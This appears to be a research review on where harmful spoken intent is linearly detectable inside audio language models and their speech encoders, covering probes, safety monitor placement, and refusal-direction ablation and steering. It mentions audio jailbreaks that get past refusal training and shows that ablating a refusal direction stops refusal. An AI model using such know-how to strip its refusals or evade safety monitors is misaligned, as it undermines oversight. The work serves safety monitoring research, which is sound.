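# Where Spoken Harmful Intent Becomes Linearly Detectable Inside Speech Models

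## How speech models are built and how a linear probe reads them

An audio language model accepts sound as input and answers in text or speech. Developers usually build one by joining two existing networks: a speech encoder, which turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, and a text language model, called the backbone, which produces the answer. The backbone has normally gone through safety training, so it refuses a typed request for help with fraud. Spoken requests get past that training more easily than typed ones, which is the starting point of *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026).

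Researchers can look for signs of harm inside a speech model before it answers. They take the vectors at some layer and check whether a simple classifier can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. It is still unclear at which layer this first works for speech, and whether that layer is also the right place for a safety monitor or an intervention that changes the answer.

### One request, from waveform to first token

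Suppose a user asks, "How can I make a fake bank statement?" in a four-second recording. Voxtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, is a convenient example because its technical report, *Voxtral* (2025), gives rates and sizes for every part.

A four-second recording at 16,000 samples per second is a list of 64,000 numbers. A fixed calculation, with no learned parameters, measures the energy in 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, which produces a spectrogram with 400 columns. Two small convolution layers then halve the rate to 50 frames per second. At this point each frame is a vector that depends on less than a tenth of a second of sound. Mohamed, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning*, call such vectors localised, and call vectors that depend on a long stretch of the input contextualised.

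The encoder's Transformer layers contextualise the frames. Each layer updates every vector through attention, a weighted mix of information from other positions. Voxtral's encoder comes from Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and its attention draws on both earlier and later frames. The frame for "make" can therefore carry information about "statement", which the user says a second or more later. Whisper's input must also be 30 seconds long, so the software pads the recording, and only 200 of the encoder's 1,500 output frames cover speech.

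Next comes the audio interface, the component that maps encoder output into the backbone's input space. In Voxtral it is a small network that also cuts the rate by a factor of four, to 12.5 vectors per second, which leaves 50 vectors for the spoken question. Mistral's team tried rates from 50 down to 6.25 per second. On a spoken question-answering test, 12.5 beat 50 by 1.5 points. Their guess is that one audio vector then holds about as much information as one text token. Other models use other interfaces. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, list plain linear maps, strided convolutions and the Q-Former, in which a fixed number of learned query vectors collect information from the frames by attention. The rates differ too. For 30 seconds of sound, *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) gives 750 vectors in Qwen2-Audio and 300 in LLaMA-Omni2. (Some models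 have no separate encoder at all.)

The audio vectors then enter the backbone in one sequence with the text tokens of the prompt. Attention here runs backwards only, so a position depends on itself and on what came before it. Each layer adds its result to a running vector at every position, which researchers call the residual stream. The last position of the prompt is the first that is certain to have the whole request available, and its vector after the final layer gives a score, or logit, for every token that could open the answer. In the notation of Lin and colleagues, with encoder $\mathcal{E}$, projector $\mathcal{P}$, audio $a$ and embedded text $e_t$, the model generates an answer $y_1,\dots,y_I$ with probability

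$$P(Y\mid a,t)=\prod_{i=1}^{I}P\big(y_i\mid y_{<i},\ \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{E}(a)),\ e_t\big).$$

The first token of a response is a good clue to whether the model is refusing. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) collected 300 refusals from Qwen2.5-Omni, and all of them began with "I'm".

Voxtral's encoder takes in the whole utterance, but some encoders process only part of it at a time. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes an encoder whose attention is limited to two-second blocks so that the model can start work while the user is still talking. The four-second question falls into two such blocks, so no single encoder frame can depend on both "make" and "statement". *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes windows of one to eight seconds, and *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) keeps a variable window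 at a rate of only 6.25 vectors per second. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes Xiaomi's newer design, in which attention in the audio tokenizer runs only backwards and a later stage lets four neighbouring frames inform one another in both directions. The vectors in the encoder's last layer can therefore draw on different amounts of the recording in different models. In some models, the parts of a sentence that make it harmful are first combined in the backbone, unless the monitor itself combines the frames.

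Speech models also differ in which parts are trained. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026) describes a popular recipe in which developers train only the projector and keep the backbone frozen, and *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) finds that spoken language models often keep both large networks frozen. If a model built this way refuses a spoken request, it does so with backbone weights that developers never adjusted for speech. The Qwen Team instead froze the backbone of Qwen2.5-Omni at first and later trained all the parameters together.

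### Four places to attach a monitor

A monitor could read the encoder's frames. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) averages the output of a small Whisper encoder and passes the average to a classifier. This approach is attractive because the monitor can finish before the backbone generates a word. A monitor could also read the vectors at the interface, which are already in the backbone's format but have not been processed by any of its layers.

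The third place a probe can read is a layer of the backbone. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) reads a layer about two-thirds of the way up, and *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a middle layer chosen separately for each model. Such a monitor reuses computation the model already does, but it needs access to the model's internals.

The fourth is the transcript. A speech recogniser writes down the words, and an ordinary text classifier judges them. Arora and colleagues call this kind of chain a strong baseline for many speech tasks, but they note that recognition errors carry over into the next step, running systems in series adds delay, and tone of voice is lost. The transcript loses little when a request's harm lies entirely in its words, so any monitor inside the model has to offer some advantage over this chain.

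### What the studies label as harmful

In most of these experiments, "harmful intent" describes the meaning of a written prompt rather than a speaker's state of mind. Researchers take prompts from a text safety benchmark, where someone has already judged that answering them would help cause harm, and convert them to audio with a text-to-speech program.

The choice of harmless examples varies more, and it determines what a classifier can learn. Foo and Lee pair each of 588 harmful prompts with a template-generated prompt on the same subject, such as how incident responders contain malware. Lin and colleagues have a language model rewrite each harmful question with as few changes as possible, for example by changing a fake bank statement to an official one. For their layer-by-layer probes, Liao and colleagues also select examples by the model's response. Their harmful examples are jailbreaks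 (inputs designed to get past refusal training) that drew an unsafe answer, and their harmless examples are inputs that drew a safe one. Ranjan and colleagues use "malicious" more narrowly, for attacks on the voice system itself, such as an order to reveal its system prompt, so a plain question about making explosives does not clearly meet their definition.

Three other things tend to travel with harmful intent, and a classifier may pick up any of them instead.

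A linear probe may detect alarming vocabulary instead of harmful intent. Terms like "malware" and "bank statement" occur in both harmful and harmless requests, so a probe that relies on vocabulary will fail when the two kinds of request are paired to use similar words, but appear highly accurate when the pairs are badly matched.

*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) removes hostile tone by having one neutral voice read all 1,400 unsafe prompts. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) instead varies the speaker's emotion in harmful queries. For some requests, the voice does bear on the harm. *ParaBridge* (2026) includes cases where the safe answer changes because the speaker is a child or a child is audible in the background. Labels copied from a text benchmark cannot represent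 such cases.

A request's harmful intent is also distinct from the model's decision to refuse it. A model may answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. Even when a model answers a harmful request, the answer may be harmless. For that reason, the study of speaker emotion reports a non-refusal rate and an unsafe rate separately, and *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* sorts responses into four grades: refusals, harmless answers, answers with a warning, and plainly harmful answers. Here "harmful intent" means the benchmark's judgement of what the request asks for, regardless of its vocabulary, its delivery or the model's reaction.

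### Linear probes and AUROC

A linear probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on the hidden vectors of a frozen model. The usual kind is logistic. For a hidden vector $h$ it computes

$$p(\text{harmful}\mid h)=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the labels. Geometrically the probe is a flat boundary with harmful requests on one side. When it works on requests it has not trained on, the label is decodable at that layer. The held-out requests are essential. Given at least as many dimensions as examples, a linear boundary can almost always separate a training set perfectly, even with random labels.

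A simpler method needs no optimisation. Average the harmful vectors, average the harmless ones, subtract, and scale the result to length one:

$$r=\frac{\mu_H-\mu_B}{\lVert\mu_H-\mu_B\rVert}.$$

The score of a new request is its coordinate along this difference-of-means direction, $r^{\top}h$. A linear probe generally gives a different direction. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the best linear weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_H-\mu_B)$, so a probe, unlike the difference of means, gives less weight to dimensions that are noisy within each group.

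Both formulas take a single vector, but a spoken request produces dozens or hundreds of them. Foo and Lee, like Liao and colleagues, use the vector at the last position of the prompt in the backbone, while Verma and colleagues average over all tokens. Encoder frames have no equivalent of that last position, so encoder monitors usually average. The choice between the last position and an average can change the result.

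Most layer comparisons report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(s_H>s_B)+\tfrac12 P(s_H=s_B).$$

If three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it allows a fair comparison between layers whose vectors differ in size, but it doesn't measure whether a threshold works. A monitor can rank a new set of requests perfectly and still flag all of them if every score has drifted above the threshold chosen earlier.

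### Removing a direction, and adding one

A probe shows that information is present at a layer. Whether the model uses it is a separate matter, and finding out takes an intervention. Ablation removes the part of a hidden vector $x$ that lies along a unit direction $r$, and steering adds a multiple $k$ of the direction while the model runs:

$$\text{ablate}(x)=x-(x^{\top}r)\,r,\qquad \text{steer}(x)=x+k\,r.$$

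Foo and Lee also rescale the ablated vector to its original length, so that a change in length cannot explain the effect. If ablating the direction changes the output but ablating random directions does not, the output depends causally on that direction at that layer.

A layer with two features shows how far the two kinds of evidence can diverge. Suppose every harmful request produces the vector $(1,1)$ and every harmless one produces $(0,0)$, so each feature identifies harm perfectly. The refusal step depends only on the second feature and triggers when it exceeds 0.5.

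| Change to the vector | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1), refused | (0, 0), answered |
| Ablate the first feature | (0, 1), refused | (0, 0), answered |
| Ablate the second feature | (1, 0), answered | (0, 0), answered |
| Add 1 to the first feature | (2, 1), refused | (1, 0), answered |
| Add 1 to the second feature | (1, 2), refused | (0, 1), refused |

A probe on the first feature has an AUROC of 1.0, so it would be a flawless monitor, but it would be useless for steering because ablating that feature changes nothing.

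The difference-of-means direction in this example is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Ablating it turns $(1,1)$ into $(0,0)$ and stops refusal, because the direction mixes the feature that matters with the one that does not. A large effect therefore shows that something along the fitted direction matters, but not what it is. A null result is also ambiguous. If refusal instead triggered when either feature exceeded 0.5, ablating only one would change nothing because the other would still trigger refusal, even though the model uses both.

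A direction can separate harmful from harmless speech well but have little effect on refusal. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone, Foo and Lee separate the two with an AUROC of at least 0.997, but ablating the direction there lowers their measure of refusal by only 0.10, compared with 7.10 for the same operation at layer 16.

### One direction or two

These tools come from work on text models. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates refusal in the chat models they examined. They computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions and selected the direction from one layer. Erasing it at every layer made the models stop refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

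It was less clear what the direction represented. A well-behaved model refuses harmful instructions and answers harmless ones, so in ordinary data the labels "harmful" and "refused" nearly coincide, much like the two features in the example above. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the labels by adding harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They then compared two readout positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the chat template's closing markers. An accepted harmful request lay closer to other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to other accepted requests at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction from the first position was almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a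 cosine similarity of about 0.1.

Steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make it refuse, so refusal alone could not show that the two play different roles. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless instructions, where the right answer is "No", steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

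A reader commenting on the authors' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out a weakness in the design. "No" is the correct answer here and also a word of refusal, but a model that gives this answer has not declined to answer. The authors conceded that their refusal direction may work at the shallow level of producing refusal words. That weakens their account of refusal, but the evidence for a separate harmfulness direction still holds, since only that direction changed the verdict. They also found that harmfulness directions vary more across categories of harm than refusal directions do, so a probe fitted on fraud may transfer poorly to, say, self-harm.

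A monitor built on the harmfulness signal reached 75% accuracy on harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. The position problem is more acute in audio models. Foo and Lee take their vectors from the end of the prompt, as do Liao and colleagues. This is where Zhao and colleagues found that text models group requests by whether they would refuse them. Foo and Lee therefore call their direction refusal-linked and do not claim that it measures harmfulness.

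## What each layer of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT encodes

A speech encoder on its own doesn't answer or refuse requests, so a probe on its layers has no refusal signal to pick up. The probe can still wrongly classify speech as harmful because of a voice, a word or a recording condition, and how easily that happens depends on what each layer encodes. Much of the layer-by-layer work covers wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Both encoders learn from recordings without transcripts, and many later encoders build on their design.

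### Training on hidden stretches of speech

Both models begin with seven convolutional layers that turn the waveform into one vector every 20 milliseconds. A stack of Transformer layers follows, 12 in the Base size and 24 in Large, and HuBERT also has an X-Large size with 48. By convention, layer 0 is the output of the convolutional part. During training, both models mask stretches of these vectors, and the Transformer learns to infer the masked content from the surrounding speech. The two models use different training targets for this task.

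Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, mask about half of the time steps, in spans that average 299 milliseconds. The target for a masked step is a discretised copy $q_t$ of the convolutional vector at that step. The model has to pick it out of a set $Q_t$ of 101 candidates, and the 100 wrong ones come from other masked steps in the same recording. If $c_t$ is the Transformer's output at step $t$ and sim is cosine similarity, the loss is

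$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t,q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde q\in Q_t}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t,\tilde q)/\kappa)},\qquad \kappa=0.1.$$

wav2vec 2.0 is trained with a contrastive loss. The target comes from below the first Transformer layer, so the top layers have to produce something close to a description of local sound.

In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) prepare the targets in advance with k-means clustering, which sorts frames into a fixed number of groups by similarity. They then train the model to predict the group of each masked frame. In the first round they cluster MFCCs, a standard hand-designed description of the short-term spectrum, into 100 groups. In the second they cluster vectors from layer 6 of the trained model into 500 groups and train a new model, HuBERT Base, from scratch on these labels. The Large and X-Large models use labels from layer 9 of HuBERT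 Base, so they are in effect third-round models.

The second set of labels matches speech sounds much more closely. With 500 groups in each case, knowing a frame's MFCC group removes about 29% of the uncertainty about its phone (a single speech sound, such as the "f" in "fake"), while knowing its layer-6 group removes about 69%. *WavLM* (2021) describes a model that also predicts labels derived from HuBERT, but with noise and other voices mixed into the input.

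### Measuring a layer with canonical correlation

Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, compared layers mainly with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which measures how closely two sets of vectors are linearly related. They wanted to avoid training a classifier on each layer, because a classifier's score depends partly on how the researcher designs and trains it.

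Suppose the aim is to find out how much word meaning layer 7 contains. The researchers cut recordings into words and average the layer-7 frames within each word, which gives a vector $x$ for every spoken word. They pair it with a vector $y$ from an outside source. For meaning, the source was GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from text in which words with similar uses lie close together. CCA then looks for one weighted sum of the entries of $x$ and one of the entries of $y$ that correlate as strongly as possible across all the pairs:

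$$(v_1,w_1)=\arg\max_{v,w}\ \mathrm{corr}(v^{\top}x,\;w^{\top}y).$$

The first pair of weighted sums has correlation $\rho_1$. The next pair is also chosen to correlate as strongly as possible, but each sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier one from the same vector. This continues until there are as many pairs as the smaller vector has dimensions. Pasad and colleagues then take a weighted mean of the correlations, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the input. For example, correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a score of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for a plain mean.

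The choice of $y$ determines which property CCA measures. It can be spectrogram values for acoustic detail, or, for word identity, a vector with a 1 in the position for that word and 0 everywhere else. If $y$ were a single yes-or-no label such as "harmful", CCA would find only one correlation, and the best direction would match that of the ideal linear probe for two Gaussian groups. CCA and linear probes should therefore give broadly similar results for where a label is easy to read.

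CCA can also overfit because it fits many weights, and the 2021 study fitted and scored the directions on the same data. In a follow-up on 11 models, *Comparative Layer-wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) scored the directions on held-out data and found the same trends. They also ran a randomly initialised network, whose vectors changed little from layer to layer, so the patterns below come from training, not the architecture.

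### wav2vec 2.0: content in the middle, sound at both ends

In wav2vec 2.0, the outputs of the last convolutional layers and the first Transformer layers correlate strongly with a spectrogram. In the 12-layer Base model, Pasad and colleagues found phone information strongest around layers 6 and 7, word identity in about the same layers, and word meaning at layers 7 and 8. In the 24-layer Large model trained on 60,000 hours of speech, phone information peaked at layer 11 and again at layers 18 and 19. Word identity was about equally strong from layer 12 to layer 18, and word meaning peaked more narrowly, at layers 14 to 16.

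Similarity to layer 0 falls through the middle layers, then rises again towards the top, as if the model were rebuilding its input. This happens because the top layers are trained to match a version of the convolutional vectors. The last two layers often break the trend, but the irregularity disappears when the researchers mask the input and look only at masked positions. A monitor reading those two layers would run on unmasked speech, for which the loss never trained them.

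All of these measures use only the frames within the word, but attention can move information to frames elsewhere in the recording. A layer's word score can therefore fall even when the model still encodes the information, and a monitor that averages the whole utterance might recover some of it.

There is modest evidence that the layers encode word meaning. On standard tests of whether two words have similar meanings, the best layer of the Large model beat two baselines, one comparing spellings and the other pronunciations. It did worse than GloVe and Speech2Vec, a model trained to learn word meaning from speech.

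Pasad and colleagues also examined wav2vec 2.0 after fine-tuning for transcription, which adds an output layer and trains the model to produce characters. The return towards the input disappears. The upper layers change most, and in the Large model word identity becomes easier to read in layers 19 to 24. The meaning measures show no comparable gain, presumably because a system can spell out a sentence without representing what it means. To test whether the original top layers were a poor starting point for transcription, the researchers reset the last three layers of the Base model before fine-tuning it on ten minutes of transcribed speech. The word error rate on clean speech was 44.1%, compared with 49.0% without the reset.

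### Words, grammar and sentences

Because GloVe vectors mix grammar with meaning, Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2023) measured the two separately in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* For meaning, they used vectors that record how often a word occurs in each of 41 broad senses. For example, "family" scores 0.96 for a group and 0.04 for an act. For grammar, they used the share of a word's uses in each part of speech. Across ten models, pronunciation peaked in lower layers than grammar or meaning did. In wav2vec 2.0, these word properties correlated best at layers 5 to 7 of 12 in Base and 8 to 11 of 24 in Large. In HuBERT and WavLM, they peaked in much higher layers.

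For the Large model, that is well below layers 14 to 16, where the 2021 study found the peak for meaning. The two studies used different word vectors, samples and data splits, any of which could account for the gap. The peak layer therefore depends on the measure as well as the model, and the figures for Large models are best treated as a wide range.

The 2023 study also shows that results depend on how a word's frames are read. Word-identifying information is concentrated near the middle of a word, where a single frame correlates with word identity as well as the average of all the word's frames does. Averaging can also hide information. When the researchers averaged each word's frames and compared words by cosine similarity, wav2vec 2.0 was much worse than HuBERT and WavLM at recognising that two recordings contained the same word. The gap almost closed when they trained a small recurrent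 network to read the frames in order, with average precision (a summary of performance over all thresholds) of 0.93 for wav2vec 2.0 Base, 0.94 for HuBERT Base and 0.95 for WavLM Base.

One of their tests uses whole sentences, so it is more relevant to harmful requests than any single-word measure. Four people read out 638 pairs of sentences that other people had rated for similarity of meaning. The researchers averaged all the frames of each recording, compared the averages by cosine similarity and correlated the results with the human ratings. Counting the words that two transcripts share gives a correlation of 0.4. The best layers scored at least 50% higher than that, and the top score of 0.64 came from a version of HuBERT trained on images as well as speech. A text model given the transcript reached 0.77. Averaged speech vectors therefore contain something about a sentence beyond its list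 of words, but less than a transcript does.

The word results also leave open whether a layer encodes the word "fake" or only its sounds. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, trained a linear probe to name the current word, out of 8,217, from a single 20-millisecond frame. Accuracy peaked somewhat above 90%, in layers 9 and 10 of 12 in HuBERT Base and layers 7 and 8 of 12 in wav2vec 2.0 Base. They then estimated the average vector for each phone and subtracted it from every frame with that phone. In HuBERT's layer 9, this cut the accuracy of a phone probe from 86% to 28%, but the overall pattern of word accuracy remained. Subtracting averages for sequences of three phones reduced word accuracy more, especially for words of three to six phones, though accuracy in the best layers stayed well above what those sequences alone would allow.

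These frames must therefore contain information from the rest of the word or its surroundings. Huo and Dunbar note that a representation can identify a word without encoding its meaning. They also criticise tests that compare whole vectors by cosine similarity, including one that compared near-homophones with synonyms, because irrelevant dimensions can mask information that a few dimensions encode well.

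### Why HuBERT keeps words in its upper layers

In the 2022 comparison, phone and word information appeared in higher layers in HuBERT and WavLM than in wav2vec 2.0. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 differ in both their loss and their targets, so either could explain this. An earlier finding by Hsu and colleagues hinted that the targets mattered more. First-round HuBERT's best features were around layer 6, and those in its last few layers were much worse, whereas second-round features generally improved with depth.

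*Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (Huo and Dunbar, 2025) tested the two explanations separately. It trained two versions of HuBERT for two rounds each, one with the original loss and one with wav2vec 2.0's contrastive loss. The choice of loss made little difference. In the first round, word scores for both versions peaked at about 0.60 at layers 6 and 7 of 12, then fell almost to their starting level. In the second round, they peaked at about 0.66 at layer 9 and fell much less in the last layers.

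A wav2vec 2.0 model trained for 500,000 updates, as many as two rounds of HuBERT combined, still behaved like a first-round model, so longer training could not explain the change. A third round of HuBERT raised the word scores again. Speaker information was strongest in the final layers of first-round models, but it dropped there in the second round and dropped further in the third.

Huo and Dunbar suggest that the last layers convert the content of the middle layers into whatever the targets require. Word information decreases toward the last layers if the targets describe raw sound, but more of it remains if the targets come from the middle of an earlier model, which already represents speech more abstractly. The effect of fine-tuning for transcription fits this account, since the new targets are characters. The experiments covered only Base models, and only phones, words and speakers.

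### When phones and grammar appear during training

Two studies from 2026 track how these patterns develop during training. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues trained both Base models from scratch, saved copies between update 100 and update 650,000, and fitted probes to all 12 layers of each copy. Phone identity developed slowly. The F1 score (which combines precision and recall), averaged over 38 phones, rose from about 0.18 in both models to 0.83 in wav2vec 2.0 and 0.76 in HuBERT.

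In wav2vec 2.0, the best layer for phones settled at 7 or 8 by about update 20,000. In HuBERT, the best layer was 1 at the start, 5 at the end of the first round and 9 in the second. Both rounds use the same loss, and the second model already peaked at layer 9 after 250,000 updates, the full length of the first round. This again suggests that the change of targets moved the peak. Layer 5 led by less than 0.002, which is weak evidence that it was the best layer, but averages over groups of layers show the shift clearly. From the end of the first round to the end of the second, the average over layers 10 to 12 rose from 0.61 to 0.74, while layers 1 to 3 barely changed. The main probes had a hidden layer, but a linear probe found the same best layers.

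Absolute pitch, by contrast, was easiest to read from layer 1 at every stage of training. Both models also reached most of their final score on finding phone boundaries after only 100 updates. A probe can therefore get a good deal of acoustic information from an encoder that has learned almost nothing. This makes an untrained encoder a useful control for a harm probe. If the probe works nearly as well on the untrained encoder, it is probably using acoustic differences between the two sets of recordings.

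Grammar is the last linguistic structure to appear. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six 12-layer models on 831 hours of Dutch: two wav2vec 2.0 models, two first-round HuBERTs and two second-round HuBERTs. Their baseline was a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on non-speech sounds. With one of their nine measures, they tested whether distances between word vectors, after a linear transformation, match distances in the sentence's grammatical tree.

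In wav2vec 2.0, most linguistic measures overtook the non-speech baseline around training update 10,000. Parts of speech took until about 25,000 and the grammatical tree until about 50,000. With training doubled to 200,000 updates, only the tree measure kept improving consistently. This matters for harmful requests because the harm often depends on who does what to whom.

In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, word and grammar measures mostly peaked together at layer 7 of 12. In second-round HuBERT, meaning and grammar peaked in earlier layers than phones and word forms, then fell in the final layers, where phones and word forms remained strong. This contradicts the 2023 study, in which pronunciation peaked in earlier layers than grammar and meaning in every model. The two studies used different languages, measures and amounts of training, and the Dutch tests used recordings of a single reader,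 so the order in HuBERT is unsettled. In both studies, meaning was strongest before the last layer.

### Where the voice goes

*Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026) partly supports the view that lower layers encode the voice and upper layers discard it. How much of the voice the upper layers seem to discard depends on the recordings. On one Mandarin corpus, probes for speaker identity peak at more than 99% accuracy, at layer 1 of 12 in wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM and at layer 5 of 12 in HuBERT, and still reach about 95% at layer 12. On another corpus, accuracy in WavLM falls from about 97% in the lowest layers to about 76% in layers 9 to 12.

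Larger models complicate the account further. *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) probed 11 models for speaker identity and five other properties. In several Large and X-Large models, speaker accuracy dips at intermediate depths and then rises again. In wav2vec 2.0 Large, the best layer for identifying the speaker is 19 of 24, with 96% accuracy. A likely reason is that this layer is close to where the model's representations become more similar to its acoustic input again. Speaker accuracy still peaks at layer 3 of 24 in HuBERT Large and WavLM Large, and at layer 6 of 48 in HuBERT X-Large. Chiu and colleagues split their data by utterance and used a probe with a hidden layer, so the accuracies may be somewhat inflated.

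WavLM Large seems to separate speaker information from speech content more cleanly across its layers. Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?*, trained classifiers that learned how much weight to give each of its 24 layers. The classifiers relied mainly on layers up to 12 for speaker tasks and on later layers for phone recognition and intent classification. Learned weights are an imperfect guide, though, because in the 2022 comparison their average rank correlation with single-layer performance was 0.66, compared with 0.90 for the CCA word score. Ashihara and colleagues also compared the layers directly and found that layers 13 to 22 resemble one another but not the layers near the input and output. A 12-layer WavLM trained on the same 94,000 hours had a similar group around layer 11, but a 12-layer WavLM trained on 960 hours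 did not, so this specialisation may need a lot of data. *INSPIRE* (2026), a benchmark for searching speech recordings, reports that in both HuBERT Large and WavLM Large, lower to middle layers work best for finding a speaker, while intermediate to higher layers work best for finding dialogue by its content.

Speaker information in a layer doesn't necessarily prevent a linear probe from detecting harmful intent there. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) finds that wav2vec 2.0 encodes phones and speakers in largely orthogonal subspaces, so a linear probe can use phonetic information and ignore speaker information. But the probe will learn to ignore speaker information only if the harmful and harmless requests come from the same voices.

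### What the map predicts for a harm monitor

None of these studies measured harm, so any prediction about it is an extrapolation. The closest task is classifying the intent of spoken commands, which Pasad and colleagues included in their 2022 comparison. For that task and two similar ones, the best single layer was always among the top three by CCA word score. If spoken harm works the same way, a monitor should do best on layers with high CCA word scores.

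The table gives the best layer for several properties, with each model's depth in brackets.

| Property | wav2vec 2.0 Base (12) | HuBERT Base (12) | wav2vec 2.0 Large (24) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch level | 1 | 1 | 1 | Chiu and colleagues |
| Speaker | 3 | 0 | 19 | Chiu and colleagues |
| Phone | 7–8 | 9 | 11 and 18–19 | Tanibata and colleagues for Base, Pasad and colleagues (2021) for Large |
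| Word | 7–8 | 9–10 | 12–18 | Huo and Dunbar (2026) for Base, Pasad and colleagues (2021) for Large |
| Speaking rate | 8 | 9 | 15 | Chiu and colleagues |
| Emotion | 7 | 11 | 15 | Chiu and colleagues |

For a 12-layer model, this suggests probing layer 7 or 8 in wav2vec 2.0 and layer 9 or 10 in HuBERT. In wav2vec 2.0 Large, the plausible range is about layers 8 to 18. The last few layers of either wav2vec 2.0 model should be a poor choice. HuBERT's last layers may still work for a monitor that depends on vocabulary, but they are riskier for one that depends on meaning. If a harm probe performs about as well at layer 1 as at layer 8, it has probably found a difference in voice, pitch or recording conditions.

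The table also shows that emotion and speaking rate are easiest to read at about the same depth as words, so a probe at the best layer for words could still learn that harmful requests sound angry or hurried. The emotion figures need some caution, because at least 84% of the clips in that dataset are labeled "neutral", and a probe could score well by guessing "neutral" every time.

These layer numbers apply only to wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Whisper, whose encoder Voxtral uses, was trained on transcribed speech, and the fine-tuning results suggest that this changes the upper layers especially. A larger limitation is that nearly all the measures concern single words. A layer that encodes words well should distinguish a request for a fake bank statement from a request for an official one. But "How do I stop my neighbour from poisoning my dog?" and "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" share most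 of their vocabulary, so separating them depends on how the words relate. Only the sentence-similarity test and the grammatical-tree measure provide evidence about such relations here.

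## Whether speech encoders recognise intent or only words

Even the evidence that encoders represent the meaning of single words is hard to interpret. A layer that precisely encodes a word's sound also identifies the word, and many properties of its meaning follow from its identity. *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (Choi, Pasad and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares sound and meaning directly, in effect testing whether the vector for "dog" is closer to the one for "dig" or "puppy".

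### Near-homophones and synonyms

The synonyms came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by shared sense. To find near-homophones, the researchers wrote each word as a string of phones, counted the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other, and divided by the length of the longer string. "Mind" and "mound" differ in one phone out of four, so their distance is 0.25. That is within the cutoff of 0.4, which only about one random pair in a thousand meets. "Caffeine" and "patio" are too far apart at 0.6. Two recordings of the same word gave an upper bound on similarity, and random pairs gave a lower bound.

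A researcher can extract a word's features from a recording in two ways. Feature slicing runs the whole sentence through the encoder and keeps the frames that fall within the word. Audio slicing cuts the waveform first, so the encoder receives only the word. With feature slicing, the words in every kind of pair looked almost equally similar, probably because attention mixes the rest of the sentence into every frame. Choi and colleagues used audio slicing for most of the study, to isolate the word.

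That choice makes it harder for the test to detect whether an encoder represents meaning. WordNet lists "take" as a synonym of "study" because the two share one sense, but a word without context has no particular sense. Even a system that represents word meaning well would give some of the synonym pairs dissimilar representations.

The researchers then averaged each word's frames into one vector. They also tried using only the middle frame, which preserved word identity better but left synonyms farther apart. They measured similarity with the cosine and subtracted the average for random pairs, because the raw values were all close to 1.

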